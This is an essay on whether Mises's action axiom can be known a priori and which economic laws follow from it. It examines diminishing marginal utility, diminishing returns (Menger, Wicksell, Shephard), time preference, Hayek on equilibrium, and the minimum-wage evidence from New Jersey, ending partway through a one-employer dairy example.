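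An economist can protect the axiom from any study of human minds by saying that a man acts if his behavior tends toward some outcome. But then ants carrying off his crumbs also act, and so does a thermostat that switches on his heating when the room falls below 19 degrees. We could even apply Mises's categories to the thermostat, with 19 degrees as the end, the boiler as the means and a burst pipe as the loss. The economist can then no longer claim to know the axiom from the inside, because it covers ants and thermostats, and she only has experience of being human.

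Psychologists have looked for behavior that people do not consciously control, and some of their best-known results are unreliable. In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after rearranging sentences containing words associated with old age. In 2012 a team in Brussels led by Stéphane Doyen repeated the experiment with infrared timers and found no slowing. In a further experiment, students slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to.

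Other automatic effects are well established. In a task that J. Ridley Stroop introduced in 1935, people name the color of the ink a word is printed in. They take longer if the word "green" is printed in red ink, because they can't help reading it. Researchers have repeated this result many times.

Neither experiment would have troubled Mises much, even if both had held up. The students walked down the corridor because they wanted to leave, whether they walked fast or slowly. People in Stroop's task are trying to name colors, and Mises could have classed the involuntary reading with reflexes. But the task shows that a single behavior can have both intended and involuntary parts. Economists who want to know why shoppers take the milk at eye level have to separate the two, and shoppers may not be able to tell them apart by reflection.

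Mises's best way out of the dilemma is his rule that behavior counts as action if the person could have controlled it. On this view, the man with three cartons acted because he could have walked past the shelf. An ant presumably has no such control. The rule requires the ability to deliberate, but not deliberation every time. Still, whether a particular person could have stopped himself is a question of fact, and a hard one with addicts. Under this rule, an economist can also infer less from a purchase. If the man never compared the milk with anything else, it is doubtful that he ranked it above the bread he could have bought.

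### Which Mises?

Mises's writings do not settle how he would have defended the action axiom. Scheall finds in them the strong claims that people's knowledge of action comes from reason alone and that it is more certain than anything experience could teach. In 1933 Mises wrote that we grasp ends, means and preference "from within", as we grasp the truths of logic.

Yet Mises also suggested that human knowledge may have evolved, insisted that everybody can err, and showed some sympathy for judging ideas by their practical success. He never explained how the axiom is exempt from evolution and error, and he denied that economists adopt it for convenience. Some readers have therefore seen him as a strict follower of Kant, others as a forerunner of Popper's theory of testing, and still others as someone who held that people can revise any belief to fit the rest of what they know.

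Scheall suggests that the number of incompatible readings may be a sign that Mises had no consistent view, since every statement follows from a contradiction. He also raises the possibility that Mises exaggerated or disguised his position in print. He concludes that nobody knows what justification Mises intended, and that Austrian economists therefore can't deliberately follow his apriorism, whatever method they actually use.

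The last step goes too far if "following" Mises only means doing as he did, because economists can deduce theorems from the axiom and decline to test it without knowing why he thought this was justified. Scheall's conclusion is sound if it concerns Mises's reasons. Anyone who wants to show that the method is right has to choose a justification and argue for it, since quoting Mises won't identify one. Linsbichler finds Scheall's assessment convincing and offers his own defense of praxeology, whether or not Mises would have agreed with it.

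### Laws of reality that people can get wrong

Smith's way of defending the axiom is to keep it as a claim about the world but give up the claim that nobody can be mistaken about it. Barry Smith, in *In Defense of Extreme (Fallibilistic) Apriorism*, an article from 1996, points out that scientists rely on many assumptions that nobody obtained by observation. His main example is a law about parts:

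if A is part of B, and B is part of C, then A is part of C.

We know without a survey that if a latch is part of a gate and the gate is part of a fence, the latch is part of the fence.

According to Smith, the law is not analytic in the usual sense either. A statement is analytic in that sense if replacing its words with their definitions turns it into a law of logic. "All bachelors are unmarried" becomes one when we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man". But Smith thinks "part" has no such definition, because people need the idea of a part before they can define anything else. He also doesn't think the law merely records how people talk, since a piece of a piece of a stone would still be a piece of the stone if nobody had ever spoken. He infers that some truths are a priori because the world has an intelligible structure. He finds such truths in the study of colors, promises and laws,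 and he counts Austrian economics among the few disciplines of this kind that anyone has worked out in detail.

Smith's defense differs from Rothbard's mainly in how it treats error. He observes that scientists have changed their basic assumptions over time and that the old ones sometimes contradicted the new, so they can't all have been true. Research on the relations between geometry and physics, he notes, has led people to revise assumptions that they had not taken from observation. Some assumptions that economists now find self-evident may therefore be false as well.

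This view helps answer an objection from Milton Friedman, whom Block quotes. Friedman asked what two followers of Mises can do if they reach opposite conclusions and neither can find a mistake in the other's logic. He thought they could only fight, because they refuse to look at evidence. Smith answers that they can settle the matter as other scientists settle disputes between hypotheses, using both empirical and a priori considerations.

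Smith's argument against the linguistic view is weaker than it looks. A square stone would have four sides in a world without speakers, but most philosophers still call "squares have four sides" analytic. A fact about a stone can be independent of language even if the sentence that states it is true because of what its words mean. A defender of the linguistic view can say that the law about parts helps fix what people mean by "part". The law also has apparent exceptions in ordinary speech. A goalkeeper's hand is part of the goalkeeper, and the goalkeeper is part of the team, but few people would call the hand part of the team. To keep the law, we have to specify which sense of "part" we mean.

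The law about parts also concerns what it is to be a part, whatever things exist, while the action axiom, "human beings act", concerns one species. A closer match to the law would be "whoever acts uses some means to reach some end". That may well be a truth about the nature of action, but we can't learn from it who acts. A follower of Mises who accepts Smith's view can also no longer dismiss a report from a town in advance, because Smith allows empirical research to count against a priori assumptions.

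### A rule of language

Linsbichler starts by observing that people can explain human behavior without the axiom. Behaviorists ascribe purposes to nothing, while what Mises called "primitive man" ascribes them to rivers and clouds as well as to people. Suppose that a flood destroys the bridge to a dairy and milk sales fall. A behaviorist treats both the flood and the change in shopping as effects of earlier causes, "primitive man" thinks the river was angry, and a praxeologist ascribes purposes to the shoppers but not to the river. Linsbichler argues that neither observation nor introspection can conclusively rule out the alternatives. He suggests that perhaps door handles have goals and people do not, and asks how we would ever find out.

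The door handle example supports a serious inference, though Block takes it for a joke. Linsbichler treats goals and beliefs as theoretical entities, things that a scientist assumes in order to explain observations. He thinks that if no observation we can now make would conflict with ascribing them to human beings and to nothing else, we had better call the axiom a definition. He leaves open whether brain researchers might one day identify particular thoughts and so test the axiom.

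Linsbichler's version of the axiom has two parts. The first is that all and only human beings have goals and beliefs that are related in a certain way. The second is that a piece of a person's behavior is an action if and only if it stands in a certain relation to her goals and beliefs. He does not spell out these relations. He calls the exact formulation a major open problem and says economists need it to check whether their theorems follow.

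People can choose a definition and still be certain of it. In most countries a date begins at midnight, while in the Jewish calendar it begins in the evening. Once we adopt the midnight rule, "Tuesday begins at midnight" is certain, and anyone who looks for evidence against it has misunderstood it. But we can still ask whether to adopt the rule, based on which one suits railways or religious festivals. Linsbichler takes this distinction from Rudolf Carnap, the Vienna Circle philosopher whose lectures Hutchison had heard. On this view, the action axiom is true by definition within a language, and we choose between languages on practical grounds.

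On his account, a method is conventionalist if people could have adopted other conventions and they justify their choice by its usefulness, not by observation or intuition. The choice is still not a matter of taste, because deciding what is useful depends on evidence as well as values. For example, asking customers what they want often helps a dairy plan, but apologizing to a river has not helped anyone prevent floods. Mises argued similarly when he defended treating other people as acting beings on the grounds that it had worked.

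Linsbichler then tests his proposal against four requirements he finds in Rothbard's writings: the axiom's falsehood must be inconceivable, and the axiom must be empirically meaningful, independent of historical events and absolutely true. He judges that both his approach and Rothbard's meet the requirements about meaning and history, because Rothbard asked only for a loose connection between the axiom and the physical world. Neither approach fully meets the inconceivability requirement, since an economist can always step outside her language and imagine behaviorism, although the axiom can't be false within that language. Linsbichler thinks Rothbard fails his own requirement of absolute truth, because strong inner conviction doesn't guarantee truth. The conventionalist meets it because the axiom is true by definition.

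The comparison on absolute truth is a little generous to conventionalism, because any definition would pass, even a useless one. Linsbichler acknowledges that whether a sentence is true depends on what its words mean. For example, "Murray is a libertarian" can become false if we decide to call somebody else Murray. Rothbard wanted to know that people act, and an agreement to describe them that way would not have satisfied him.

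Some defenders accept that the axiom is analytic but deny that anyone chose it. Linsbichler discusses the philosopher Michael Oliva Córdoba, of the Hamburg group that Polleit counted among the axiom's allies, who holds that the axiom is true because of a proper grasp of the concept of action. Linsbichler objects that we would need some kind of intuition to tell whether our grasp was proper. That question doesn't arise for a convention such as when the day begins, since no one would claim that people who start the day in the evening have failed to grasp the concept of a day.

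Unlike Linsbichler, Lipski would add testable hypotheses to the axioms, but the two disagree less than it appears. Suppose the hypothesis is that people in some town buy less milk at a higher price. Linsbichler keeps it in the "if" part of a conditional, while Lipski makes it an axiom and derives the conclusion directly. Either way, an economist needs evidence for the hypothesis before she should believe the conclusion, and has reason to doubt the hypothesis if the conclusion turns out false. Linsbichler allows that Lipski's theories might explain more, but Linsbichler's arrangement shows which parts of the theory depend on evidence.

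Block objects from the opposite side. He rejects a "mild" apriorism because he thinks a priori knowledge, like pregnancy, does not come in degrees. More importantly, he thinks a conventionalist gives up half of the axiom's value, because he wants statements that are as certain as definitions and also help explain real events. He is right that conventionalists lose this combination. But to show that praxeologists ever had it, he relies on the argument from denial, which establishes only that some people act at some times.

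### Einstein and the surveyor

Mises claimed this combination most clearly in his answer to Albert Einstein, who had said in a 1921 lecture, *Geometry and Experience*, that mathematical theorems are not certain as far as they refer to reality. Einstein explained that geometry by itself consists of whatever follows from its axioms. It becomes a science of the world once somebody adds the claim that solid bodies, such as measuring rods, fit together as the lengths and angles in Euclid's system do. People can then test it and may find that it is false.

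Triangles on the surface of the earth show the difference. Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. If we draw a triangle on a globe of radius R, using the shortest routes along the surface as its sides, and call its area T, the angles add up to

180° + (T / R²) × (180° / π).

The angles of a triangle of 1,000 square kilometres on the earth add up to about 0.0014 of a degree more than 180, and nobody would notice the excess in a single field. But a triangle that runs from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back to the pole has three right angles, which make 270 degrees. Euclid's proof contains no mistake, but his axioms do not fit lines on a globe. Since Einstein's general theory of relativity, physicists have also used a different geometry to describe the space around heavy bodies. Kant had cited geometry as an example of a priori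 knowledge about the world, which is why Smith thinks such knowledge can need revision.

In a case like this, Smith would say that people were mistaken about the structure of space and have learned better. Henri Poincaré thought physicists could keep Euclidean geometry whatever they measured, if they were willing to complicate their account of how rods and light rays behave. He expected them to choose the most convenient combination of geometry and physics. Linsbichler's defense of praxeology resembles Poincaré's view of geometry. Mises refused to apply that view to economics because he thought economists know action from the inside.

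Conventionalists can't appeal to such inside knowledge, so they have to accept for economics what Einstein said of geometry, that its propositions don't refer to reality insofar as they are certain. If the council sets a minimum price and every carton of milk is sold, conventionalists can still say that each buyer chose what he ranked highest, because that is how they have decided to use the words. But being certain of this doesn't help the councillor predict what will happen in the next town.

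Conventionalists also have to change how they criticize other economists. Hoppe holds that the claims of other schools can't be deduced from the axiom, or even contradict what can be deduced from it, and he treats this as proof of error. For a conventionalist, an economist who describes markets in another language has made no logical mistake, though her language may be less useful.

If the action axiom is a convention, defending it over the alternatives takes evidence that it is more useful. A surveyor uses Euclidean geometry for a field because the error is too small for her instruments to detect, and she knows this because people have measured larger triangles. An economist who recommends the language of ends and means similarly has to show where it helps people understand markets better than the alternatives do.

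## Which economic laws follow from the axiom alone?

If the action axiom is certain, as Mises held, how much economics does it imply? Mises told readers to accept a theorem unless they could find an error in the reasoning, and critics can look for errors without collecting data. They can show that a law does not follow from the axiom by describing a consistent case in which everybody acts and the law is false. An economist who wants to keep the law then needs another premise to rule that case out. Mises reasoned this way himself when he decided that the burden of labor was not a priori, because he could imagine people who never tired of work.

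Four claims that Austrian economists rely on are worth checking: each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before, additional work on the same land eventually adds less to output, people prefer satisfaction sooner rather than later, and markets bring people's plans into agreement.

### Sacks of grain and eggs

Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who taught Mises in Vienna, illustrated the law of marginal utility with a farmer who lives alone and has five sacks of grain to last him until the next harvest. He needs one sack to survive and another to stay strong. He feeds a third to his poultry, distils brandy from a fourth, and feeds the last to parrots that amuse him. If rats ruin any one of the sacks, he stops feeding the parrots. If he had only four sacks and lost one, he would give up the brandy, which matters more to him than the parrots.

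We can write the uses in the order he ranks them, u₁ ≻ u₂ ≻ u₃ ≻ …, and derive the law in four steps.

1. A farmer with n sacks puts them to his n highest-ranked uses, from u₁ to uₙ.
2. The sacks are all alike, so losing any one of them costs him only uₙ.
3. If he had n + 1 sacks, losing one would cost him only uₙ₊₁.
4. He ranks uₙ above uₙ₊₁, so a sack is worth less to him when he has more of them.

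Rothbard states the law in much the same way in *Man, Economy, and State*. In a chapter reproduced in the Mises Institute's *Production*, he sets the value of each unit equal to the utility of the least valued use that the supply currently serves. He derives the law in the book's opening chapter. In a note there, reproduced in the Mises Institute's *The Fundamentals of Human Action*, he says the chapter consists solely of the logical implications of human action.

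But only the first step follows from the idea of action. The second assumes that the farmer does not care which sack he loses, which is the indifference that Nozick and Rothbard's followers argued about. The derivation also assumes that his ranking of uses stays the same when the number of sacks changes, that each use takes exactly one sack, and that the value of one use does not depend on the others.

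Suppose the farmer has, instead of poultry, a cow that needs two sacks of grain to survive the winter. He ranks a living cow above both brandy and parrots. If he has one sack left after feeding himself, he makes brandy, because one sack cannot save the cow. If he has two, he feeds the cow. The second sack is worth more to him than the first, although he has acted purposefully in both cases. So the law of marginal utility does not follow from the axiom alone.

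Rothbard discussed a case of this kind. A cook needs four eggs to bake a cake. With fewer, she puts each additional egg to a less urgent use. A fourth egg makes the cake possible, so it seems to be worth more to her than the third. Although preferences are only rankings, we could observe this in what she is willing to swap. She might refuse to give a pot of jam for a third egg but agree to give it for a fourth.

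Rothbard replied that a good is a supply whose units all serve a person equally well, not a physical thing such as an egg. The fourth egg lets the cook do something that the others did not, so it is not a unit of the same good, and the law of diminishing marginal utility does not apply. To apply the law, we have to treat each set of four eggs as one unit.

A second shoe is worth more than the first, but nobody thinks this refutes the law of diminishing marginal utility, because we all count shoes in pairs. The unit is harder to choose for eggs, because people use them singly as well as in sets, and we can't choose it until we know what the cook is planning. If she wants a cake that takes eight eggs, the second four are worth more to her than the first four, so we have to count in eights.

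An economist who may enlarge the unit whenever the law fails has turned the law into a definition, as Hutchison's chemists could do with their law about gases. The law then holds for every supply whose units have passed the test, but a grocer who sells single eggs cannot use it to predict whether this customer will pay less for the fourth egg.

The law is still a good guide to most shopping, because people use eggs for many separate purposes, and one customer who needs exactly four has little effect on a shop with a thousand customers. These reasons are facts about how people cook and how many customers shops have.

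Deriving the law of demand from marginal utility requires a further assumption. The family that buys more bread when its price rises may still value each additional bread dinner less than the one before, consistent with diminishing marginal utility. To conclude that people buy less of a good when its price rises, an economist has to assume that the increase does not force them to give up more expensive foods, as it did this family.

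### Karl Menger checks the proofs

According to the law of diminishing returns, if a farmer keeps adding workers to the same field, each additional worker will eventually add less to the crop than the one before. Mises told the mathematician Karl Menger that economists could prove some of their propositions. He gave this law as an example and referred Menger to the literature for the proofs.

Menger knew that literature well. Scheall and Schumacher's *Karl Menger as Son of Carl Menger* recounts that he learned Austrian economics from his father while in primary school, and at sixteen was sorting his father's notes for a second edition of the *Principles*. He presented his findings to the Viennese Economic Society on December 30, 1935, and published them in two parts the next year. He had examined proofs by Mises, Böhm-Bawerk and the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, and judged them all invalid.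 He also showed that the law did not follow from the assumptions economists usually made.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who edited the journal that printed the paper, wrote in his diary the next day that Menger's talk had been brilliant and that Mises had talked "pure nonsense" in the discussion. Mises wrote to Menger that he had learned a great deal from the paper.

Menger did not claim that the law was false, since he held that a law can be true even if a particular proof of it fails. He added that even a correct derivation from generally accepted propositions does not settle whether a law holds, which only experience can show. He objected to economists who thought their proofs made tests unnecessary.

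One argument for diminishing returns, which Menger rejected, is that without them a country could grow all its food in a single flower-pot by putting enough work into it. But a limit on the pot's yield does not determine how the yield approaches that limit. Suppose that successive hours of work add 8 grams of food, then 0, 4, 0, 2, 0, 1 and so on. The total never exceeds 16 grams, but there is no point after which every hour adds less than the hour before.

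Wicksell's proof was more careful. Say that A hours of work on a whole farm produce a crop P, and that the farm would yield p without any work, for example as grazing. Now halve the hours and concentrate them on half the land, leaving the other half to the cows. The worked half yields P/2 and the other half p/2, so output per hour is

(P/2 + p/2) ÷ (A/2) = (P + p) / A.

This is more than the P/A that the farmer gets from the full number of hours, so output per hour falls as she adds work. Wicksell called the law "a theorem of mathematical necessity".

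Menger pointed out that the proof assumes that half the work on half the land yields at least half the crop, that the two halves do not interfere with each other, and that the land yields something by itself. It follows from these assumptions that average output falls, but not that marginal output, which is what each additional worker adds, falls as well. A farmer deciding whether to hire somebody needs to know the marginal output.

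Here is a made-up field that yields 10 loads of cattle feed without any workers.

| Workers | Loads of feed | Loads per worker | Loads added by the last worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | – |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 8.7 | 6 |

The average falls all the way down the table, but the third worker adds more than the second did. A farmer who trusts that each worker will add less than the last can therefore lose money. Suppose a worker's wage is worth 4.5 loads. She hires one worker, sees that a second would add only 4 loads, and stops. She keeps 16 − 4.5 = 11.5 loads. With three workers she would have kept 26 − 13.5 = 12.5.

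Wicksell could have answered that this farmer is managing two workers badly. She could run half the field as she would run the whole field with one worker, which takes half a worker's time and yields 8 loads. She could run the other half as she would run the whole field with three workers, which takes one and a half workers' time and yields 13. Two workers would then produce 21 loads instead of 20. Given his assumptions, marginal output never rises for a farmer who manages her workers as well as she can.

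Each added worker may increase output by the same amount even as output per worker falls. If a field yielded 10, 16, 22 and 28 loads with zero, one, two and three workers, each worker would add 6 loads, while output per worker would fall from 16 to 11 and then to 9.3. Wicksell's assumptions allow this, so they do not imply that marginal returns diminish.

### Why scarcity is not enough

Mises tried to prove the law of diminishing returns from scarcity. In a passage from his 1933 book, reprinted in the Mises Institute's *Epistemological Problems of Economics*, he argued that if returns on land did not diminish, nobody would want more land and it would be a free good. He cited the same pages by Böhm-Bawerk that Menger later found faulty.

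Thirteen years after Menger's paper, *Human Action* repeats the argument for a narrower law. There Mises claims only that, if the amounts of the other inputs stay fixed, some amount of the remaining input gives the highest output per unit. He calls this amount the optimum. In his example, a machine produces p with two workers, 3p with three, 6p with four, and 7p with either five or six. Output per worker is highest with four, at 1.5p.

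Mises leaves many other questions to experience, such as whether more lubricant makes a machine run proportionally better. But he holds that the existence of an optimum is "valid a priori", and that investigating it on farms is needless and vain.

In his proof, he supposes that the optimum does not exist, so a farmer could make up for any loss of land by working more. Land would then have unlimited productive power, he says, and she would not care how much of it she had. He compares such land to a coffee recipe, which nobody has to economize because it works for any number of cups.

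To test this, suppose that b hectares of land and c days of work produce

10 × √(b × c)

sacks of grain. Neither land nor work produces anything without the other. With 4 hectares and 25 days the farmer gets 10 × √100 = 100 sacks. With 1 hectare and 100 days she also gets 100. She can make up for any loss of land with enough extra work, just as Mises supposed. But losing three hectares costs her 75 more days of work a year, so she cares a great deal about her land. Land would be worthless to her only if her time were worthless too. The recipe is different, because nobody has to use more beans when he has less of the recipe.

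This farm also has no optimum. On 4 hectares, 25 days of work yield 4 sacks a day, 4 days yield 10 sacks a day, and one day yields 20. A quarter of a day yields 10 sacks, or 40 a day. However little she works, she could get more per day by working less. So the law of returns as Mises states it is false for this farm, even though land is scarce and the farmer acts.

No real farm is like this, since nobody harvests ten sacks of grain after a few hours' work in a year. Two facts that people learned by farming restore the optimum. First, a hectare can yield only so much, so output per day must eventually fall towards zero. Second, very little work yields nothing at all, so output per day has to rise before it can fall.

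In the Mises Institute edition of his treatise, Rothbard defines the optimum as Mises does, but he writes that the law rests on "the very fact of the existence of human action." The farmer with the square-root formula also acts, so the existence of action alone does not establish the law.

### What Shephard had to assume

More than thirty years later, Morgenstern urged Ronald Shephard, an engineering professor at Berkeley, to work on the problem. The research report Shephard (1969), *Proof of the Law of Diminishing Returns*, sets out what a valid proof requires. The published version, Shephard (1970), *Proof of the law of diminishing returns*, is dedicated to Morgenstern and appeared in the journal that had printed Menger's paper.

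Shephard noticed that even textbooks were inconsistent about what kind of law this was. Paul Samuelson had called it a fundamental law in one place and an "often-observed" regularity in another.

Shephard began with a general description of technology, considering all the combinations of inputs that can produce each rate of output. He assumed ten properties of these sets. For example, extra fertilizer never reduces the crop, because a farmer can leave it in the shed. Doubling every input at least doubles output, because she can do the same thing twice. Shephard also assumed that no efficient method of producing a given output uses unlimited amounts of any input, which he called "an obvious physical fact". The square-root formula violates this condition, because under it a farmer can replace almost all her land with ever more work. It belongs to the Cobb-Douglas functions, a family of formulas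 that economists use all the time.

Finally, he assumed that some group of inputs is essential, meaning that nobody can produce anything without it. He then proved that if the supply of these inputs is small enough, output has a ceiling, however much of the other inputs a farmer adds. A given increase in the other inputs must therefore eventually add less output than it did at some earlier point.

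This is weaker than the usual law. The flower-pot that yields 8, 0, 4, 0, 2 satisfies it because every increase is eventually followed by smaller ones, although the increases do not shrink steadily. To get closer to the usual law, Shephard assumed that doubling all inputs exactly doubles output. Marginal returns then never rise, but they can stay constant, as in the field where every worker adds 6 loads.

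To derive strictly falling returns, he also had to assume that mixing two methods of producing the same output always produces more than either method alone. This contradicts his condition about unlimited inputs, so he dropped that condition. He concluded that the traditional forms of the law need assumptions "contrived to obtain the result".

Shephard added that if anyone finds an efficient production system that violates his laws, economists have to change the assumptions. He treated the proof as a way of finding out what the law depends on. Färe and Primont (2002) showed in *Inada Conditions and the Law of Diminishing Returns* that Shephard's law contradicts a set of assumptions about production that economists find useful for studying growth. People act purposefully under either set of assumptions, so the action axiom can't help economists choose between them.

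### Would anyone ever eat the cheese?

Mises held that people always prefer a given satisfaction sooner rather than later, other things being equal. Economists call this time preference, and Mises used it to explain interest. If people value 100 euros now above 100 euros next year, a lender will ask for more than 100 euros back.

Mises's proof of time preference, in chapter 18 of *Human Action*, starts with an imaginary man who does not prefer satisfaction sooner rather than later. He would not consume today, because he could just as well wait. Tomorrow he would face the same choice and wait again, so he would never consume anything. Since people do consume, they must prefer satisfaction sooner.

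We can apply this to the dairy farmer, who has put a cheese aside.

1. She does not prefer eating the cheese today to eating it tomorrow.
2. So she keeps it until tomorrow.
3. Tomorrow she faces the same choice and decides in the same way.
4. So she never eats it.

The second step does not follow from the first. If she does not mind which day she eats the cheese, she may eat it today. Rothbard would have objected that nobody who acts is indifferent, but the step fails even without indifference between her options. Suppose she has two cheeses for two days, and a second cheese on the same day pleases her less than the first. Give the first cheese of any day a value of 5 and the second a value of 3. The numbers are only a convenient way of ranking her plans:

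both today: 5 + 3 = 8

one each day: 5 + 5 = 10

both tomorrow: 5 + 3 = 8.

She ranks one cheese each day highest, so she eats one today, even though a cheese tomorrow counts for exactly as much in her plans. She consumes at once without any time preference because she likes variety from day to day more than a feast.

The third step has a different fault. It assumes that her ranking stays the same. If she is saving a cheese for her daughter's visit on Sunday, she prefers to wait on Friday and Saturday, and on Sunday she eats it. Mises could hardly object that her ranking must stay the same, since he had insisted that a person's ranking may change between Monday and Wednesday.

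The argument does work in one unusual case, where a bottle of wine gets slightly better every year without end and its owner will live forever and never prefers a pleasure merely because it comes sooner. She always does better to wait another year, so she never drinks it. A mortal owner has to open the bottle at some point or leave it to her heirs, and Mises had conceded that people know from experience that they grow old and die.

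A defender could argue from what a single choice demonstrates. When the farmer eats the cheese today, she shows that she preferred eating it today to waiting. That is true in Rothbard's sense of demonstrated preference, but by the same reasoning she demonstrates a preference for later when she keeps a cheese for Sunday.

Rothbard considered a similar objection, in which a man in winter prefers ice next summer to ice now. He answered, much as he had about the eggs, that ice in summer gives a different satisfaction from ice in winter, so they are different goods, and time preference applies only to the same satisfaction at different times. This is reasonable for ice, since most people want it when it is hot. But if we may call the later satisfaction different whenever somebody waits, no choice to wait can conflict with the law of time preference.

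Most people are probably impatient about many things, with good reason, since they may die or lose what they have saved. An economist can use this to explain interest, as long as she treats it as a claim about people that has exceptions. Someone who pays to keep her savings in a safe-deposit box, for example, has chosen to have slightly less money later instead of spending it now.

### Two dairies and one town

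The laws of utility and time preference concern what one person wants. Friedrich Hayek argued in his lecture *Economics and Knowledge* that economists need something more to go from one person to a market. He later told Hutchison that he had wanted to "explain gently to Mises why I could not accept his a priorism".

Hayek accepted that one person's choices are a matter of logic. If we know what a dairy owner wants and believes, we can work out which plan suits her, because everything we need is in her own mind. But her plan also depends on what she expects other people to do, and their plans depend on her. According to Hayek, several people are in equilibrium when their plans are compatible, so that each can do what she intends without being surprised by the others. Whether people get closer to this state depends on how they find out about one another's plans, which is a question of fact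 that the logic of choice does not answer.

Hayek wondered why sociologists had not systematically studied which people have compatible aims. Karl Menger had made a start in a 1934 book on ethics, which used mathematics to work out when people who accept different norms can form a cohesive group. *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger* recounts that Hayek found the results not yet very illuminating but looked forward to a larger treatise.

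The town with a minimum price for milk shows why learning matters. Households want 70 litres at 1.50 euros. Suppose two dairies can each bring at most 60 litres and unsold milk is wasted, so each owner wants to bring exactly as much as she can sell. In the first week each expects the other to stay at home, so both bring 60 litres, and 50 of the 120 go unsold.

Suppose first that each owner expects the other to bring 60 litres again next week. That leaves 10 of the 70 litres, so each brings 10 and the town gets only 20. Each then expects the other to bring 10, so both bring 60 again.

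Now suppose the owners are more cautious, and each moves only halfway from what she brought last week to what looks best. Each brings 35 litres, halfway from 60 to 10. The households buy all 70, and neither owner has a reason to change.

| Week | Litres in town if owners adjust fully | Litres in town if owners adjust halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 20 | 70 |
| 3 | 120 | 70 |
| 4 | 20 | 70 |

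The owners have the same aims in both columns and use the means they think best, so nobody violates the action axiom. But their plans become compatible in one column and never do in the other. To predict which will happen, an economist has to know how dairy owners in that town form their expectations.

A follower of Mises could reply that real owners would soon notice the pattern, and that those who kept guessing wrong would lose money and leave the trade. Mises described entrepreneurs this way, and the description is often accurate. But the reply assumes that people recognize their mistakes, that those who guessed well in the past will go on guessing well, and that customers' tastes don't change faster than sellers can learn about them. Economists can study whether these assumptions hold, and the answers may differ from one trade to another.

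The same applies to the law that the price of a good tends to become uniform throughout a market, which Rothbard lists right after the law of returns in the Mises Institute's chapter on production. If milk costs 1 euro in one village and 1.20 in the next, somebody can profit by buying it in the first and selling it in the second. The gap closes only if somebody hears about it, can afford the drive and expects the difference to last until he arrives.

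For each law, the table lists what purposeful action contributes and what an economist has to add.

| Law | What purposeful action contributes | Added premises |
|---|---|---|
| Additional units of a good are worth less | People serve the uses they rank highest | The units are interchangeable; each use takes one unit; the worth of a use does not depend on the others; the ranking stays the same |
| Some amount of work gives the highest output per day (Mises's law of returns) | People care about inputs that help them reach their ends | A piece of land can yield only so much; very little work yields nothing |
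| Each additional worker eventually adds less | Producers choose the best method they know | Doubling all inputs exactly doubles output; mixing two methods yields more than either |
| People prefer a satisfaction sooner | Someone who consumes now chose this over waiting | People are impatient or fear that they will not live to enjoy it; the satisfaction is the same at both times |
| People's plans come to agree | Each person follows a plan that suits her aims and beliefs | People learn about one another's plans in a way that corrects their mistakes; conditions change slowly enough for them to do so |

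## Can observation count against a deduced law?

An economist who adds a premise about farms or shoppers to the action axiom may be wrong about it, and observation may reveal the error. Mises's followers accept this for some premises but deny that market data can refute a properly deduced law. Economists have tested two laws that bear on this dispute: that a minimum wage puts people out of work, and that people buy less of a good when its price rises.

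### Fast food in New Jersey

A minimum wage is a price floor for labor, so the reasoning is the same as for milk. Hoppe writes that whenever the government enforces a minimum wage above the existing market wage, "involuntary unemployment will result". He thinks this follows logically from the description of the case, and that wanting to test it is as confused as checking Pythagoras's theorem by measuring triangles.

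On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighboring Pennsylvania kept its at $4.25. In *Minimum Wages and Employment*, Card and Krueger (1994) surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the increase and again about eight months later. An interviewer visited the 39 restaurants that didn't answer the second survey, in case they had closed. Six had closed permanently, and Card and Krueger counted them as having no workers. The table gives the average number of workers per restaurant, counting each part-time worker as half a worker.

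| | New Jersey | Eastern Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| After the rise | 21.0 | 21.2 |
| Change | +0.6 | −2.1 |

Employment in New Jersey rose by 2.76 workers per restaurant relative to Pennsylvania (2.7 in the table because of rounding), or about 13 per cent. The margin of error is nearly as large as the estimate, so this is weak evidence that the minimum-wage increase created jobs, but it counts against a large loss of jobs.

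Most of the difference comes from jobs that Pennsylvania restaurants lost, so it matters whether New Jersey restaurants would have lost as many without the new law. Card and Krueger checked this by looking at New Jersey restaurants that had already paid $5 or more and so hardly had to raise wages. These lost 2.16 workers on average, about the same as in Pennsylvania, while the New Jersey restaurants that had paid $4.25 added workers.

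Other economists distrusted the telephone survey. In *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, Neumark and Wascher used restaurants' payroll records and found that employment in New Jersey fell by 4.6 per cent relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger pointed out in their published reply that Richard Berman, who had lobbied for the restaurant industry, initially assembled the payroll sample.

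Later studies cover many more wage increases. Economists usually report the result as an elasticity, the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in the minimum wage. Neumark and Wascher's estimate for New Jersey was −0.24, meaning that a 10 per cent increase reduces employment by 2.4 per cent. Allegretto and Dube (2016) report estimates from three designs, all close to zero. Comparing neighboring counties on either side of a state border gives 0.06. Comparing each state with a weighted mix of other states, chosen because they had followed a similar path before the increase, gives 0.04. A statistical procedure that corrects for states' existing trends gives 0.01.

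The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, lists four papers from 2010 to 2019 that each analyzed decades of minimum wage increases and found no evidence of job losses. In the most recent, Doruk Cengiz and his colleagues compared the number of jobs that disappeared below the new minimum with the number that appeared at or just above it. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) describes economists as still divided, though it acknowledges that two recent studies by Arindrajit Dube and his coauthors found little or no effect. It seems that moderate increases in the United States have not usually eliminated many jobs, and that economists don't know whether they eliminated a few.

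### A town with one dairy

Economists who find no job losses need not suppose that employers have stopped caring about costs. Suppose a dairy is the only employer in a town, and each worker adds 15 euros an hour to its income. Nine people are willing to work there for 9.50 euros an hour, ten for 10 euros, eleven for 10.50, and so on. The owner pays everyone the same wage. If she employs ten people and wants an eleventh, her hourly wage bill rises by

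11 × 10.50 − 10 × 10 = 15.50 euros,

because she also has to give the other ten a raise. The eleventh worker would bring in only 15 euros, so she stops at ten.

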